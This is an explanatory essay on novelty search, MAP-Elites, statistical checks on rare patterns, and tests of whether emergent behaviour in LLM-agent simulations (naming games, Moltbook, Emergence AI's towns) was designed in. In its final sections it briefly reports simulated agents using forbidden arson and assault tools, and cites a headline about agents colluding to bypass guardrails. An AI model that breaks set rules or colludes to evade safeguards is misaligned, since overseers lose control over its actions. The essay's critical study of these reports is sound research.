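An evolutionary algorithm ranks its candidates in every generation to decide which to copy, so experiments with these algorithms show how the rules work in practice. In *Evolution of Swarm Robotics Systems with Novelty Search*, Gomes, Urbano and Christensen (2013) simulated five robots that had to share a charging station with room for only one. Each robot started with 1,000 units of energy and used 5 a second when still and 10 at full speed, so it could last at most 200 seconds without charging. The performance score depended mainly on how many robots survived and slightly on their average energy.

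When the researchers selected for performance alone, 10 of the 30 runs came close to the maximum score, but another 10 never did much better than randomly generated controllers. In some unsuccessful runs, one robot occupied the station until the others ran out of energy. In others, the robots hardly moved, which saved energy but left them little chance of finding the station.

Novelty search, which rewards behaviour only for differing from other behaviour, did better when the behaviour descriptor contained just the number of surviving robots and their average energy. Its best solutions kept four or five robots alive. Performance fell when the researchers added the robots' speed and distance from the station. The search could keep finding new combinations of speed and distance in which few or no robots survived.

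The successful robots shared the station in three ways. Some wandered off when another robot approached. Others left and circled the station until their energy ran low. The rest stayed until they had enough energy, then moved a short distance away and waited almost motionless until they needed to charge again. The researchers considered waiting one of the most interesting solutions because it saves energy. Waiting was less common with the shorter descriptor, which led to better performance but doesn't include speed, so it can't distinguish a robot that waits from one that circles.

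One way to keep novelty search from pursuing useless behaviour is to set a minimum standard. In minimal-criterion novelty search, candidates that fall short of the standard cannot reproduce, and the algorithm ranks the rest by novelty alone. Lehman and Stanley (2010), in *Revising the Evolutionary Computation Abstraction*, compare this to natural evolution, in which organisms live in many different ways but all have to survive and reproduce.

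The standard can be hard to set. If it is too low, it has little effect on the search, and if no candidate meets it, the search is effectively random. In the charging-station experiment, only about 1% of randomly generated controllers kept even one robot alive to the end in any of ten trials, so a standard of one survivor would have excluded almost the whole first generation.

Progressive minimal-criterion search avoids this by starting the standard at zero and raising it as the population improves. In the charging experiment, the rule was

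new standard = old standard + 0.25 × (median performance − old standard)

whenever the median was above the old standard. Otherwise the standard stayed the same. Suppose it is 0.20 and the median is 0.40. The new standard is 0.20 + 0.25 × 0.20 = 0.25. If the next median is 0.35, the standard rises to 0.275, and if the median then drops to 0.10, the standard remains at 0.275. A candidate's score is its novelty if it meets the standard and zero if it doesn't.

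The researchers compared this with a weighted sum of 75% novelty and 25% performance. They first rescaled each score so that the worst candidate in each generation had 0 and the best had 1. With the longer descriptor, both methods performed significantly better than novelty search alone. With the shorter one, all three did about equally well. Both methods found the same broad range of behaviour as novelty search alone, but spent more of their time on behaviour that kept robots alive.

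A third option is multi-objective search, which applies the Pareto rule in every generation. The algorithm first keeps the candidates that no other candidate beats on novelty and performance. If it needs more, it sets those aside and finds the unbeaten candidates among the rest. According to Gomes and colleagues' review, Jean-Baptiste Mouret tried this in a maze with misleading dead ends and got only marginally better results than with novelty alone. Paolo, Coninx and colleagues (2021) warn in *Sparse Reward Exploration via Novelty Search and Emitters* that combining the two goals this way can weaken exploration. They instead alternate between searching for novelty and improving the rewarding behaviour the search has found.

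### Keeping the best of each kind

Quality-diversity search looks for many different kinds of behaviour and tries to find a good example of each. A candidate competes only with others of its own kind, so nobody has to decide how much novelty is worth. The best-known method is MAP-Elites, which Mouret and Clune (2015) introduced in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*. It works as follows:

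1. The experimenter chooses a few features of behaviour and divides their possible values into a grid of cells.
2. The algorithm generates some random candidates and measures the features and performance of each.
3. It puts each candidate in the cell that matches its features. If the cell already has an occupant, it keeps whichever performs better.
4. It picks an occupant at random, makes an altered copy, and tests and places the copy in the same way. It repeats this step until the computing budget runs out.

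In the doorway example, each cell could represent how many times in a row a robot crosses. Suppose the search has filled three cells and then tests three new pairs of robots.

| Crossings in a row | Best rate so far (per hour) | New pair's rate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 360 | 340 | The old pair stays |
| 3 | 600 | 615 | The new pair replaces the old one |
| 4 | Empty | 655 | The new pair fills the cell |
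| 6 | 720 | None | No change |

The QD-score, a common measure of progress, is the sum of the performance scores in all filled cells. It rises from 360 + 600 + 720 = 1,680 to 360 + 615 + 655 + 720 = 2,350. Most of the increase comes from the pair that crosses in fours, although pairs that cross in sixes still do better.

A high QD-score can come from a few excellent solutions or many poor ones. For example, ten cells at 72 crossings an hour score the same as one cell at 720. The score also depends on the grid. If the experimenter splits every cell in two and the search fills both halves about equally well, the score roughly doubles, even if the behaviour is not meaningfully more varied. QD-scores are therefore comparable only if the grid and the performance measure are the same.

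An analyst can make the same kind of map from existing logs, without running a search. A new pattern is then worth following up if it falls in an empty cell or beats the best known pattern in its own cell. Even pattern C from the earlier comparison might qualify, because it could be the best version yet of a familiar arrangement. A map also provides alternatives if conditions change. If engineers cut the changeover time to almost nothing, they would want robots that alternate, and the map would already contain a pair that alternates well.

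The grid has to be small enough to fill. With four features at five levels each, it has 625 cells, but with ten features it has nearly 9.8 million. Groups of agents can differ in many features, so an experimenter usually has to leave most of those features out of the grid. Patterns that differ only in the omitted features then compete for the same cell.

### Results with several agents

Rewarding novelty is riskier when agents compete, because each side improves only if its opponents are good enough to challenge it. In *Novelty Search in Competitive Coevolution*, Gomes, Mariano and Christensen (2014) evolved separate populations of simulated predators and prey that could move equally fast. A predator's score was the share of chases in which it caught the prey, and a prey's score was the share in which it escaped. The researchers selected for score alone, for novelty alone, or for novelty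 among candidates that scored at least their generation's median, and ran each method 30 times.

To measure variety, they described each chase by its length and by the agent's average speed, average distance from its opponent, and average distance from the nearest wall. They divided each of these measures into five levels and calculated how evenly a run covered the resulting regions. The coverage figures in the table include only regions where at least one method found a reasonably good solution.

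| Method | Best predator score | Predator coverage | Best prey score | Prey coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success alone | 0.88 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Novelty alone | 0.87 | 0.62 | 0.37 | 0.60 |
| Novelty above a minimum | 0.91 | 0.70 | 0.48 | 0.59 |

Selecting for novelty alone produced much weaker prey than selecting for success. Adding a minimum brought the prey's scores close to those from selecting for success, while keeping most of the extra variety. Predators scored higher with a minimum than when selected for success, but the difference was not significant.

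The extra variety was useful. When the researchers selected for success alone, 23 of the 30 runs settled on predators that drove around at full speed until they saw the prey and then chased it. Only one run explored two slower strategies that worked about as well. In one, the predator waited by a wall and rushed out when the prey came near. In the other, it turned on the spot to keep facing the prey and backed away slowly until the prey was close.

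A capable opponent can partly replace a minimum standard. When the researchers selected prey for novelty and predators for success, the best prey scored 0.46 and their coverage was 0.70, the highest of any method. Prey that behaved in new ways still had to face predators that were getting better at catching them.

Cooperative tasks are often hard because agents get no reward until several of them do the right thing at once. *Novelty Seeking Multiagent Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* (Aydeniz, Loftin and Tumer, 2023) simulates rovers that have to observe points of interest, each of which counts only if enough rovers are near it at the same time. Its method, NS-MERL, divides a rover's reward by the number of times the rover has had the same sensor readings in that episode. Near a point worth 5, a rover gets 5 × 1 = 5 the first time, 5 × ½ = 2.5 the second time and 5 × ⅓ = 1.67 the third,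 so it gains by moving on. Away from these points, its reward depends only on novelty. Each rover learns from this reward, while an evolutionary algorithm selects whole teams by the value of the points they observe.

The researchers compared these rovers with others that earned more for being closer to the nearest point. One experiment had six points, with the more valuable ones further from the centre. When each point needed five rovers and the team had 15, the novelty-seeking teams averaged 0.40 out of a possible 1, and the others averaged 0.05. The others mostly stayed near the centre, but they did better when each point needed only one or two rovers. These figures are averages of only five training runs.

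A separate test with eight rovers supports multiplying the two parts. Rovers rewarded only for the value of the points scored about the same as those rewarded for being close. Rovers rewarded only for novelty did better, and those rewarded for the product did much better still.

This seems to conflict with the earlier experiments on cooperating predators, in which rewarding individual novelty did little for the team. The results probably differ because NS-MERL uses individual novelty only to train the rovers, and selects teams by what they achieve together. The NS-MERL experiments show that rewarding rovers for novelty makes them more likely to discover teamwork, but not that the teamwork was new, because the novelty score covers only one rover's readings in one episode.

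Mix-ME (2023) adapts MAP-Elites to teams. It creates new teams by combining agents from different teams already on the map. This can bring together skills that evolved separately. But as in cross-play, agents from teams with different private conventions may fail to coordinate. The algorithm would then discard the mixed team, even if both original teams worked well.

### Rare patterns and lucky results

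Simonton points out that if nobody knows in advance whether an idea is useful, someone has to test it afterwards. Testing is hardest for the patterns that look newest. A pattern that occurs in only 4 of 200 runs may get a high novelty score because it is rare, but there are then only four results to show whether it works.

Suppose the number of crossings per hour has a standard deviation of 60 across runs. The average of 100 runs has a 95% margin of error of about 12 crossings, while the average of four runs has a margin of about 95. If a pattern appears to add 86 crossings an hour, the evidence is strong with 100 runs and weak with four.

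Choosing the best of many patterns makes this worse. If the engineers examine 100 useless patterns that each occurred in four runs, the best will appear to add about 75 crossings an hour by luck alone. The same can happen in MAP-Elites, where a pair of robots that gets a lucky score keeps its cell until another pair beats that score, so the map gradually fills with overestimates. Experimenters should retest the occupants before reporting a QD-score.

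Significance tests don't solve the problem on their own. At the usual 5% level, a test wrongly passes about one useless pattern in 20, so if the engineers test 1,000 useless patterns, they should expect about 50 false successes. Suppose instead that 20 of the 1,000 patterns help and the test detects 80% of those. The table shows what happens if the engineers test all the patterns once and then use new runs to retest the ones that passed.

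| | Useful patterns | Useless patterns |
|---|---|---|
| Found in the logs | 20 | 980 |
| Pass the first test | 16 | 49 |
| Pass again on new runs | About 13 | 2 or 3 |

The second test reduces the share of apparent successes that are false from three-quarters to about one in six, but by then the engineers have lost seven useful patterns.

They could instead use a stricter threshold in a single test. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% level by the number of tests, which gives 0.005% for 1,000 patterns. This makes even one false success unlikely, but a test that would have detected 80% of the useful patterns now detects only about 10%, or two of the 20. A less strict method, from Benjamini and Hochberg, limits the expected share of false successes among the patterns that pass. Both methods require the number of patterns the engineers examined, including those they looked at briefly and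 dropped. People rarely keep a full count, which is a good reason to use new runs.

### Finding patterns in some runs and confirming them in others

The engineers should divide the runs into a discovery group and a confirmation group before they look at any of them. They can search the discovery runs as often as they want, changing the descriptor or the time window each time. Before opening the confirmation runs, they write down what counts as the pattern, which outcome it should improve, for whom, and compared with what baseline. If they change the definition after seeing the results, they need another set of runs to confirm the new version.

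More recordings of the same pair of robots are enough to test the claim that this pair does better when it crosses in threes. But to test whether training tends to produce useful threes, the engineers have to train new pairs from different random starting points, because one pair is only one example of what training produces, however many times they record it.

In the charging-station study, Gomes, Urbano and Christensen scored each controller in 10 simulations, then tested the best one from each generation in another 100, which cut the random error by a factor of about three. But they then reported the highest score from each run of up to 400 generations, so luck probably still raised the reported scores a little. In the predator and prey study, the researchers tested the best agents from each run against the best opponents from all runs and methods. This showed whether a predator was good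 at catching prey in general or had only found a weakness in the prey it evolved with.

The engineers should score the novelty of the confirmation runs against the reference set as it stood before the discovery. If they add the discovered pattern to the set first, the distance to the nearest known behaviour will be zero when the pattern next appears.

Rare patterns may take too long to recur. If a pattern turns up in 2% of runs, the engineers would need about 1,500 new runs to see it 30 times. It would be quicker to program the robots to cross in threes in 30 runs chosen at random and let them cross in their usual way in another 30. Random assignment also guards against the possibility that threes appear only on quiet days, when everything runs smoothly anyway. The 60 runs would show whether crossing in threes works, but not whether robots would learn to do it without being told.

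## Checking whether apparent emergence was built in

A habit can be new to the engineers, save hours of waiting, and still come from something people unknowingly put into the system. Suppose language models now control the doorway robots, and the robots again cross in threes. The engineers can check whether the prompt specified groups of three, whether the training data described similar arrangements, and whether a person was steering the robots.

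| Explanation | Check | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt asked for it | Remove the suspect wording and run the robots again | The threes stop or become rarer |
| The model had read about it | Describe the doorway to single copies of the model and ask what two robots would do | Many copies suggest crossing in batches |
| A person did it | Record who sends each instruction, and run the robots with nobody able to intervene | The threes follow people's instructions and stop without them |

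### The prompt asked for it

Many experiments study social behaviour using language-model agents that play people who spread rumours, choose friends or form opinions. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2026) audits such studies by comparing each one with six principles, whose initials spell PIMMUR. Its September 2026 version covers 576 studies from 350 papers.

| Principle | What it requires | Studies that met it |
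|---|---|---|
| Profile | Agents differ in background, personality or role | 85.4% |
| Interaction | Agents respond to one another, not to figures the researcher supplies | 92.6% |
| Memory | Agents keep information from one round to the next | 83.5% |
| Minimal control | The prompt does not push agents towards the expected result | 46.7% |
| Unawareness | Models cannot tell from the prompt what the experiment is about | 37.7% |
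| Realism | Researchers compare the results with data about people, not only with a theory | 36.1% |

These percentages leave out studies that reported too little detail to judge. 91.1% of the studies broke at least one principle, and only 14 met all six.

The 91.1% figure is only partly relevant to coordination among agents, because some of the principles concern likeness to humans. Ten identical agents with no memory are a poor model of a village, but they can still coordinate. The audit's stated scope excludes studies of what a group of machines does in its own right. The principles of minimal control and unawareness are still useful here because they concern where a behaviour came from. Interaction is also worth checking, since agents that never respond to one another cannot be coordinating.

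Six language models checked each study for minimal control by reading its prompts and stated aim and looking for anything that could steer agents towards the result. On average they flagged 50.6% of the studies, but GPT-5.6 flagged 72% and Gemini 3.7 Flash only 27%. On 33 simulations that people also judged, the models' agreement with the human judgements averaged a kappa of 0.49. The models often flagged personality descriptions, which the human experts accepted as ordinary variety. The 50.6% average is therefore a rough estimate, and a flag shows only that some wording could have produced the effect.

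Changing the experiment and running it again is a better test. The audit's researchers did this with five published studies.

| Subject | What they changed | Original result | New result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake news | Removed an instruction to show confirmation bias | 56% of agents believed the news | 33% believed it |
| Friends and enemies | Made agents infer relationships from conversation instead of reading a list | 61% of trios were balanced | 34% were balanced |
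| Telephone game | Removed an instruction to pass messages on accurately | Messages kept their meaning well | Messages lost their meaning faster |
| Following the herd | Replaced a count of others' answers with a discussion | Agents often changed their answers | Agents changed them less often |
| Friendship networks | Replaced friend counts with one-to-one conversations | A few agents had very many friends | The same |

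*The PIMMUR Principles* concludes that such effects often vanish or reverse, but the five results are more mixed. A third of the agents still believed the fake news without the instruction, so the wording explains only part of the original effect. Herd behaviour shrank but disappeared only in some versions. The uneven friendship network still appeared, although the new version had 300 agents instead of 2,500.

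The friends-and-enemies experiment gives the clearest reversal. It tested a theory from social psychology that people avoid certain combinations of friendships. In the study's version, a trio is balanced if all three are friends, all three are enemies, or two friends share an enemy. If coin tosses decided every relationship, 62.5% of trios would be balanced, because five of the eight possible combinations are balanced. The 61% of trios that were balanced in the original experiment is therefore no better than chance. The 34% in the new version is more surprising, because an agent whose two friends were enemies usually kept both friendships, which people avoid according to the theory.

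Some of the changes removed an instruction but also altered the information agents had. An agent in a discussion has to infer the majority that a vote count would show it directly. Agents may well be less likely to follow a majority when they have to infer it, in which case the original herd effect was real but depended on the count.

### The model had read about it

In the original friends-and-enemies experiment, agents often named the theory in their reasoning. Hiding the theory from them lowered the share of balanced trios by 26 percentage points, while letting them talk to one another, with nothing else changed, made almost no difference. Across the audited studies, six recent models identified the experiment from its instructions in 65.2% of cases, and in 84% of cases for classic games and social dilemmas. An earlier pilot with older models found a rate of 50.8%. The audit interprets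 the rise as a sign that better models recognise more experiments, though the pilot also used a different and much smaller set of papers.

A model may recognise an experiment without acting on what it knows. Researchers have argued over this distinction in detail for the naming game. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025) repeatedly paired agents at random within groups of 24. Each agent picked one of ten letters as a name. The two agents in a pair each gained 100 points if their choices matched and lost 50 if they did not. An agent could see its own last five rounds, including its partners' choices. The prompt described a two-player game and did not mention a group, and no reward depended on the whole group agreeing.

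Groups running three of the four models had settled on a single letter by about the fifteenth round of play, while groups running Llama 2 took longer. Some letters won much more often than others, although in theory all should have been equally likely to win, and the favourites differed between models. Agents' individual preferences explained some of these wins. When all 26 letters were available, for example, groups always settled on A, which individual agents overwhelmingly preferred.

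But favourites also appeared when agents had no preference at the start. With only Q and M available, Llama 3.1 agents chose M 50.8% of the time in their first round, which is close to even, and 56.3% of the time by their third. The agents responded differently to the same experience depending on the order of the letters. After trying M and then Q and failing to match both times, they went back to M 85% of the time, but after failing with Q and then M, they went back to Q only 45% of the time. Flint Ashery and colleagues call the resulting group preference a collective bias.

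They also added agents that always used the losing letter, to see how many it would take to overturn an established convention. The share needed ranged from 2% of the group with Llama 3 (one agent in 48) to 67% with Llama 2.

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, raise two objections. First, the program contains a rule, called inventory pruning, that makes agents keep only the last name they matched on, and this rule by itself makes further matches on that name more likely. Second, the results may reflect data leakage, which means that researchers tested a model on material it had already seen. The agents may have recognised a coordination game and reproduced what they had read about how such games end, and the record of their choices would look the same as if they had coordinated without that knowledge.

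Barrie and Törnberg tested whether models recognised the game by describing it to 14 of them, ten times each, and asking what it resembled, what a player should do after a success, and how it would end. Most models recognised a coordination game and said a player should repeat a successful choice. Fewer predicted that everyone would converge on one option.

Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, defend the pruning rule as a standard part of the naming game. They say the result to explain is how pairs that have settled on different names later come to agree. To address the leakage claim, they asked models whether they were playing against one opponent or a whole population, and every model assumed one opponent. A model with that belief would advise sticking to the first name that works. If all the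 agents did so permanently, different pairs would keep different names and the group would never agree. A fixed script also can't explain why small minorities overturned conventions, or why some Llama 3.1 groups abandoned the weaker letter without a minority pushing them.

The reply is a good answer to the idea that agents were following a plan for the whole group, but a weaker answer to the idea that they had learned a local habit. Llama 3.1 agents repeated a successful name 99.4% of the time and switched after a first failure 97.3% of the time, which is close to the advice models give when asked. Flint Ashery and colleagues accept that agents may know this much, and that leakage could spoil other experiments. In informal trials with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other can refuse, most models said they had based their choices on published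 research.

Simple programs with no training data also reach agreement when they follow the naming game's rules, so anyone who chose this game should have expected agreement, and it counts as specified. The winning letter is more plausibly unspecified, because neither the theory nor the agents' first choices predicted it. The models could not have learned from published research that M would beat Q. In later work by the same group, Flint and colleagues found that populations running Qwen and Phi settled on "her" over "his", while those running GPT-4o and Llama settled on "his", although single agents had almost identical leanings. The uneven responses to particular words must still come from the models or their training, but the agents could reach the group's choice without anyone having written it down.

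### Experiments that could settle it

Flint and colleagues also ran an experiment that bears on the leakage dispute. They measured how likely a model was to choose each word for every possible memory of recent rounds, and stored the results in a table. They then simulated groups whose agents chose words using this table, and the results closely matched those of groups running the real model. The table contains only responses to one agent's recent experience, so agents can produce these results without knowing how whole groups behave. The experiment can't show whether the model learned those responses from research on coordination games or from ordinary human conversation.

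To help check whether agents are reproducing a published experiment, *The PIMMUR Principles* suggests using models such as Talkie-13B, which was trained only on historical writing and should have no information about later experiments. The naming game dates from the 1990s. If groups of agents running a model with no training text after 1950 still agreed on names, they could not have learned to do so from research on the game, though the training text would still include many descriptions of people picking up one another's words. If the groups failed to agree, the model might be bad at games, so the experimenters should first check that it can recall a partner's choice and match it.

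Experimenters could also leave the payoff rule out of the prompt and let agents work it out from their scores. They could reward matches in half the groups and mismatches in the other half. Agents that were reproducing the usual outcome would converge in both halves, while agents that responded to their scores would converge only where matches were rewarded.

To address the pruning objection, researchers need to separate the program's rule from the model's choices. *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games* (2026) does this by design. When a listener hears a word, the model answers only yes or no, and a "yes" makes the program delete every other word from the listener's list. The researchers can then count how often the model rejects a word that is on the list or accepts one that is not. They can also compare the group with one in which a simple program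 always answers correctly, and any difference between the two groups comes from the model.

Disguising the game is less promising. Barrie and Törnberg doubt that it would stop a model from recognising the structure, and later evidence supports them. In *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026), models played noughts and crosses disguised as a number puzzle. They often identified the game from the rules alone, and their performance hardly changed.

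Neutral labels can still remove some associations. *Lomekwi* (2026) tested three kinds of label for the objects in a task. Made-up words led Claude Opus to imagine a fantasy game and write its own victory messages. Random strings made it lose track of what it was holding. Single letters worked best, so letters were a sensible choice for the naming game.

Researchers should also check that a model doesn't favour some letters from the start. *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus* (2026) did this by collecting 2,000 first choices from agents with no memory, and found them spread almost evenly. This check would have caught the preference for A but not the one for M, which appeared only after agents had played a few rounds.

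### A person did it

Moltbook, a forum that opened in late January 2026, was meant to allow only AI agents to post. Within days, its agents appeared to have founded a religion called Crustafarianism, discussed a secret language and declared humanity obsolete. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) attributes most of this to people. Security researchers found that about 17,000 human accounts controlled the forum's 1.5 million registered agents, and journalists found that an exposed database let anyone post as any agent.

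Li looked for signs of human involvement in the timing of posts. Most of the agents ran on software called OpenClaw, which wakes an agent at set intervals of at least four hours to check the forum. Li reasoned that an agent left alone would post at regular intervals, and that a person prompting it would make the intervals irregular. The measure is the coefficient of variation:

CoV = standard deviation of the gaps between posts / average gap

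Gaps of 3, 4 and 5 hours have a CoV of 0.20, while gaps of 1, 1 and 10 hours have the same average but a CoV of 1.06. Li classified accounts with a CoV below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1 as human-influenced. Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% were autonomous, 54.8% were human-influenced and the rest fell in between. The remaining 82% of all accounts had posted too little to classify.

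Li then looked for the first account to post about each of six viral topics, and could classify four of the six accounts. None of the four was clearly autonomous, but if we picked four classifiable accounts at random, there would be about an even chance of the same result (0.847⁴ ≈ 0.51), so this is not strong evidence that people started the topics. Three of the four had irregular timing, and the fourth, which posted the first anti-human manifesto, was in the middle range. Li attributed the manifesto topic to people because it became much rarer after a security breach shut the forum for a few days. But the phrase "my human", which Li traced to the forum's own list of suggested topics, also became much rarer.

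Two other checks also fail to support the timing method. Li scored posts for signs such as promotional language, and sorted the owners' Twitter accounts by features such as their number of followers. Neither was significantly associated with timing, and both associations measured 0.04 on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect). Li suggests that each signal captures a different kind of human influence, which is possible.

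Li therefore relies mainly on the shutdown. When the forum reopened, 87.7% of the accounts that posted in the first six hours had irregular timing. Li takes this to mean that human-run accounts returned first. Elsewhere in the paper, Li says instead that autonomous agents resumed first because they did not need reconnecting. But the forum had reset every account's login, so a person had to reconnect each agent. An early return therefore shows that the owner was paying attention, but it does not show whether the owner wrote the posts.

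The shutdown also distorts the measure. Li gives its length as 44 hours, but the dates in the paper imply about 68. If an agent posted exactly every four hours for the whole fourteen-day study, except during the shutdown, that single long gap would raise its CoV to about 1.6, and Li's method would classify it as human-influenced. The method removes gaps shorter than a second, but Li does not describe removing the shutdown gap. Many of the accounts that came back early may have looked irregular only because they had also posted before the shutdown.

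Agents left alone can also look irregular because they do not have to post every time they wake. If an agent posts with probability p at each waking, its CoV is √(1 − p). An agent that posts half the time has a CoV of 0.71, in the middle range, and only one that posts more than three-quarters of the time counts as autonomous. The accounts that Li classified as autonomous posted a median of 11.3 times a day, but an agent that wakes every four hours wakes only six times a day, so many of them were probably running on some other schedule that a person had set.

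Regular timing shows that a program sent the posts, but not who decided what they should say. Li recognises this elsewhere in the study, treating the mechanical timing of four accounts as evidence of a human operator. These accounts produced about 32% of the comments in the first part of the study and often commented on the same post within seconds of one another. The exposed database is better evidence that people could have staged the viral posts, though it does not show how many they staged. As Li suggests, researchers could test the timing method on accounts whose operators they know.

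Whether Moltbook's agents influenced one another matters more for coordination than whether the accounts were autonomous. According to Li, an earlier study by Lin and colleagues found that more than 93% of comments received no reply and about a third of messages were copies of viral templates. In Li's own data, when one agent commented on another's post, the other reciprocated about 1% of the time, compared with 20% to 30% in human social networks. The true rate may be higher, since Li had only 11.6% of the comments. Even if every account had been autonomous, so few replies would be poor evidence that the agents were building a religion together.

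Agents can also influence one another without replying, by copying posts they read. The duplicated messages could come from this copying or from one person using the same template for many accounts. To find out which, an experimenter would have to change which posts some agents could see and compare what they wrote afterwards.

### The private language in Emergence's simulations

*Emergence World* describes the first of two sets of simulations that the start-up Emergence AI ran in 2026. Five simulated towns each had ten agents and ran for up to about two weeks. Four towns used a single model each, and the fifth used a mixture. The rules forbade violence and arson, but the agents had tools for punching, intimidating and setting fires. The company recorded 683 crimes in the Gemini town and none in the Claude town. The tools made arson possible, but they don't explain why agents used them in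 one town and not in another.

Emergence says it ran each configuration several times and the towns' broad behaviour was consistent, but its figures come from one run that it considered representative. It also says it is not making causal claims about the models. But its chief executive told Verdict that the results showed the need for safeguards based on formal verification, a mathematical proof that a system stays within set limits. In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) released the prompts and logs from these simulations, so others can check what the agents were told.

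The claims about a private language come mainly from the second set, in September. The Insider's *ИИ-агенты во время эксперимента придумали собственные «сюрреалистические диалекты» для общения*, a Russian article based on the full report, describes eight worlds of ten agents. Seven worlds each used models from a single developer, and the eighth used a mixture. *AI agents collude to bypass guardrails, a new study shows* (Angelo, 2026) also reports eight simulations. There appears to have been one run per condition, and neither article mentions repeats.

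With only one run per world, nobody can tell whether a phrase came from the model or was an accident of that run. Agents in the Mistral world used the phrase "ledger remembers who" almost 5,000 times, as a warning that a shared record kept track of past actions. Because the agents were copying one another, this is one case of a phrase catching on, not 5,000 independent ones. If Emergence ran the Mistral world 20 times and the phrase appeared in most runs, it would probably come from the model or the prompt. If each run produced a different catchphrase, the agents' interaction would be a better explanation.

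The size of the effect is also uncertain. The Insider reports that 40% of messages were unclear in the Gemini world, 35% in the OpenAI world and 30% in the Claude world, while Gazzetta.gr's *Πράκτορες ΑΙ δημιούργησαν τη δική τους ακατάληπτη γλώσσα σε ψηφιακό κόσμο* reports 40% to 55% for the same three worlds. Other language models judged whether a technically trained observer could recover each message's general meaning. Messages from the middle of a human engineering project might also fail that test, so the figures need to be compared with results for human messages.

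All three checks from the start of this section apply here. Emergence says that nobody asked the agents to invent a language, but an analyst should still search the prompts and tool descriptions for words such as "ledger". Some of the vocabulary certainly came from training. DeepSeek agents used "demurrage", an existing word for a charge on idle assets. People may also have influenced the agents' behavior during the simulations. Angelo reports that the simulations tested how models handle cybersecurity threats, so an analyst should find out which threats the company introduced and compare worlds with and without them.

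A useful control would be a single agent working for 16 days with the same prompts and tools. If its notes became just as hard to follow, the obscurity would come from a model building on its own earlier text, not from agents agreeing on meanings. The linguist Niall Curry suggests in ČT24's *AI agenti si při komunikaci tvoří vlastní zkratky, kterým vědci často nerozumí* that agents may instead be trying to communicate more efficiently and save computing power. Emergence could test that by checking whether messages became shorter as they became more obscure.

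*Lexical discovery in unknown environments orchestrated by Large Language Models* (2026) gives better evidence that agents can agree on new words. Its agents had to name unfamiliar objects. They began with many competing words and ended with one invented word for each object. The researchers estimated how long this took from 20 independent trials of each set-up. But the task required the agents to find shared names, so only the choice of words was unspecified.

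### A yes-or-no question or a matter of degree

Some researchers want a strict line between designed and emergent behaviour. Flint Ashery and colleagues call group-wide coordination emergent if it arises from purely local interactions, without a central institution. They say that, strictly speaking, an experiment cannot test for this if it rewards group-wide agreement or tells agents what the whole group is doing, though they accept that many researchers use "emergent" more loosely. The majority-following study by De Marzo and colleagues would not count as a test in the strict sense, because each agent saw everyone else's choices.

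The strict view has the advantage that other people can check claims against it, because a reward for group-wide agreement is either in the code or not. Researchers can't defend a claim of emergence by saying that the reward was small. They must also state what they left out of the design before they claim that the agents supplied it.

The argument for treating emergence as a matter of degree is that most real cases have several causes. Removing the instruction about confirmation bias reduced belief in the fake news from 56% to 33%, so neither "designed" nor "emergent" fully describes the original result. Training always contributes when agents run on language models, so a rule that counted training as design would leave almost nothing to call emergent. Group size also matters. Flint and colleagues found that GPT-4o populations given the same prompt to choose between "White" and "African"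 settled on "African" in 63% of runs with small groups and in all runs with very large ones.

Many yes-or-no labels also come from applying a cut-off to a scale. The audit counted a prompt as too controlling if at least three of the six judges objected, so one judge could decide the result. On Moltbook, nearly 30% of the classifiable accounts fell between Li's two cut-offs.

But a percentage can mislead too, and it makes little sense to say that the robots' turn-taking at the doorway is 70% designed. They take turns because the doorway is narrow and because collisions carry a penalty. If the engineers widened the doorway, the turn-taking would stop, and it might also stop if they removed the penalty. If each change alone stopped it, the doorway and the penalty would each seem to account for all of the behaviour, and their shares would add up to 200%.

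A yes-or-no answer works better for each feature of a pattern than for the whole pattern. For example, the engineers foresaw that the robots would take turns, but not that they would cross in threes. If they can remove a cause, they can also report how much the behaviour changes without it, as long as they report each removal separately and don't treat the results as shares of a whole.
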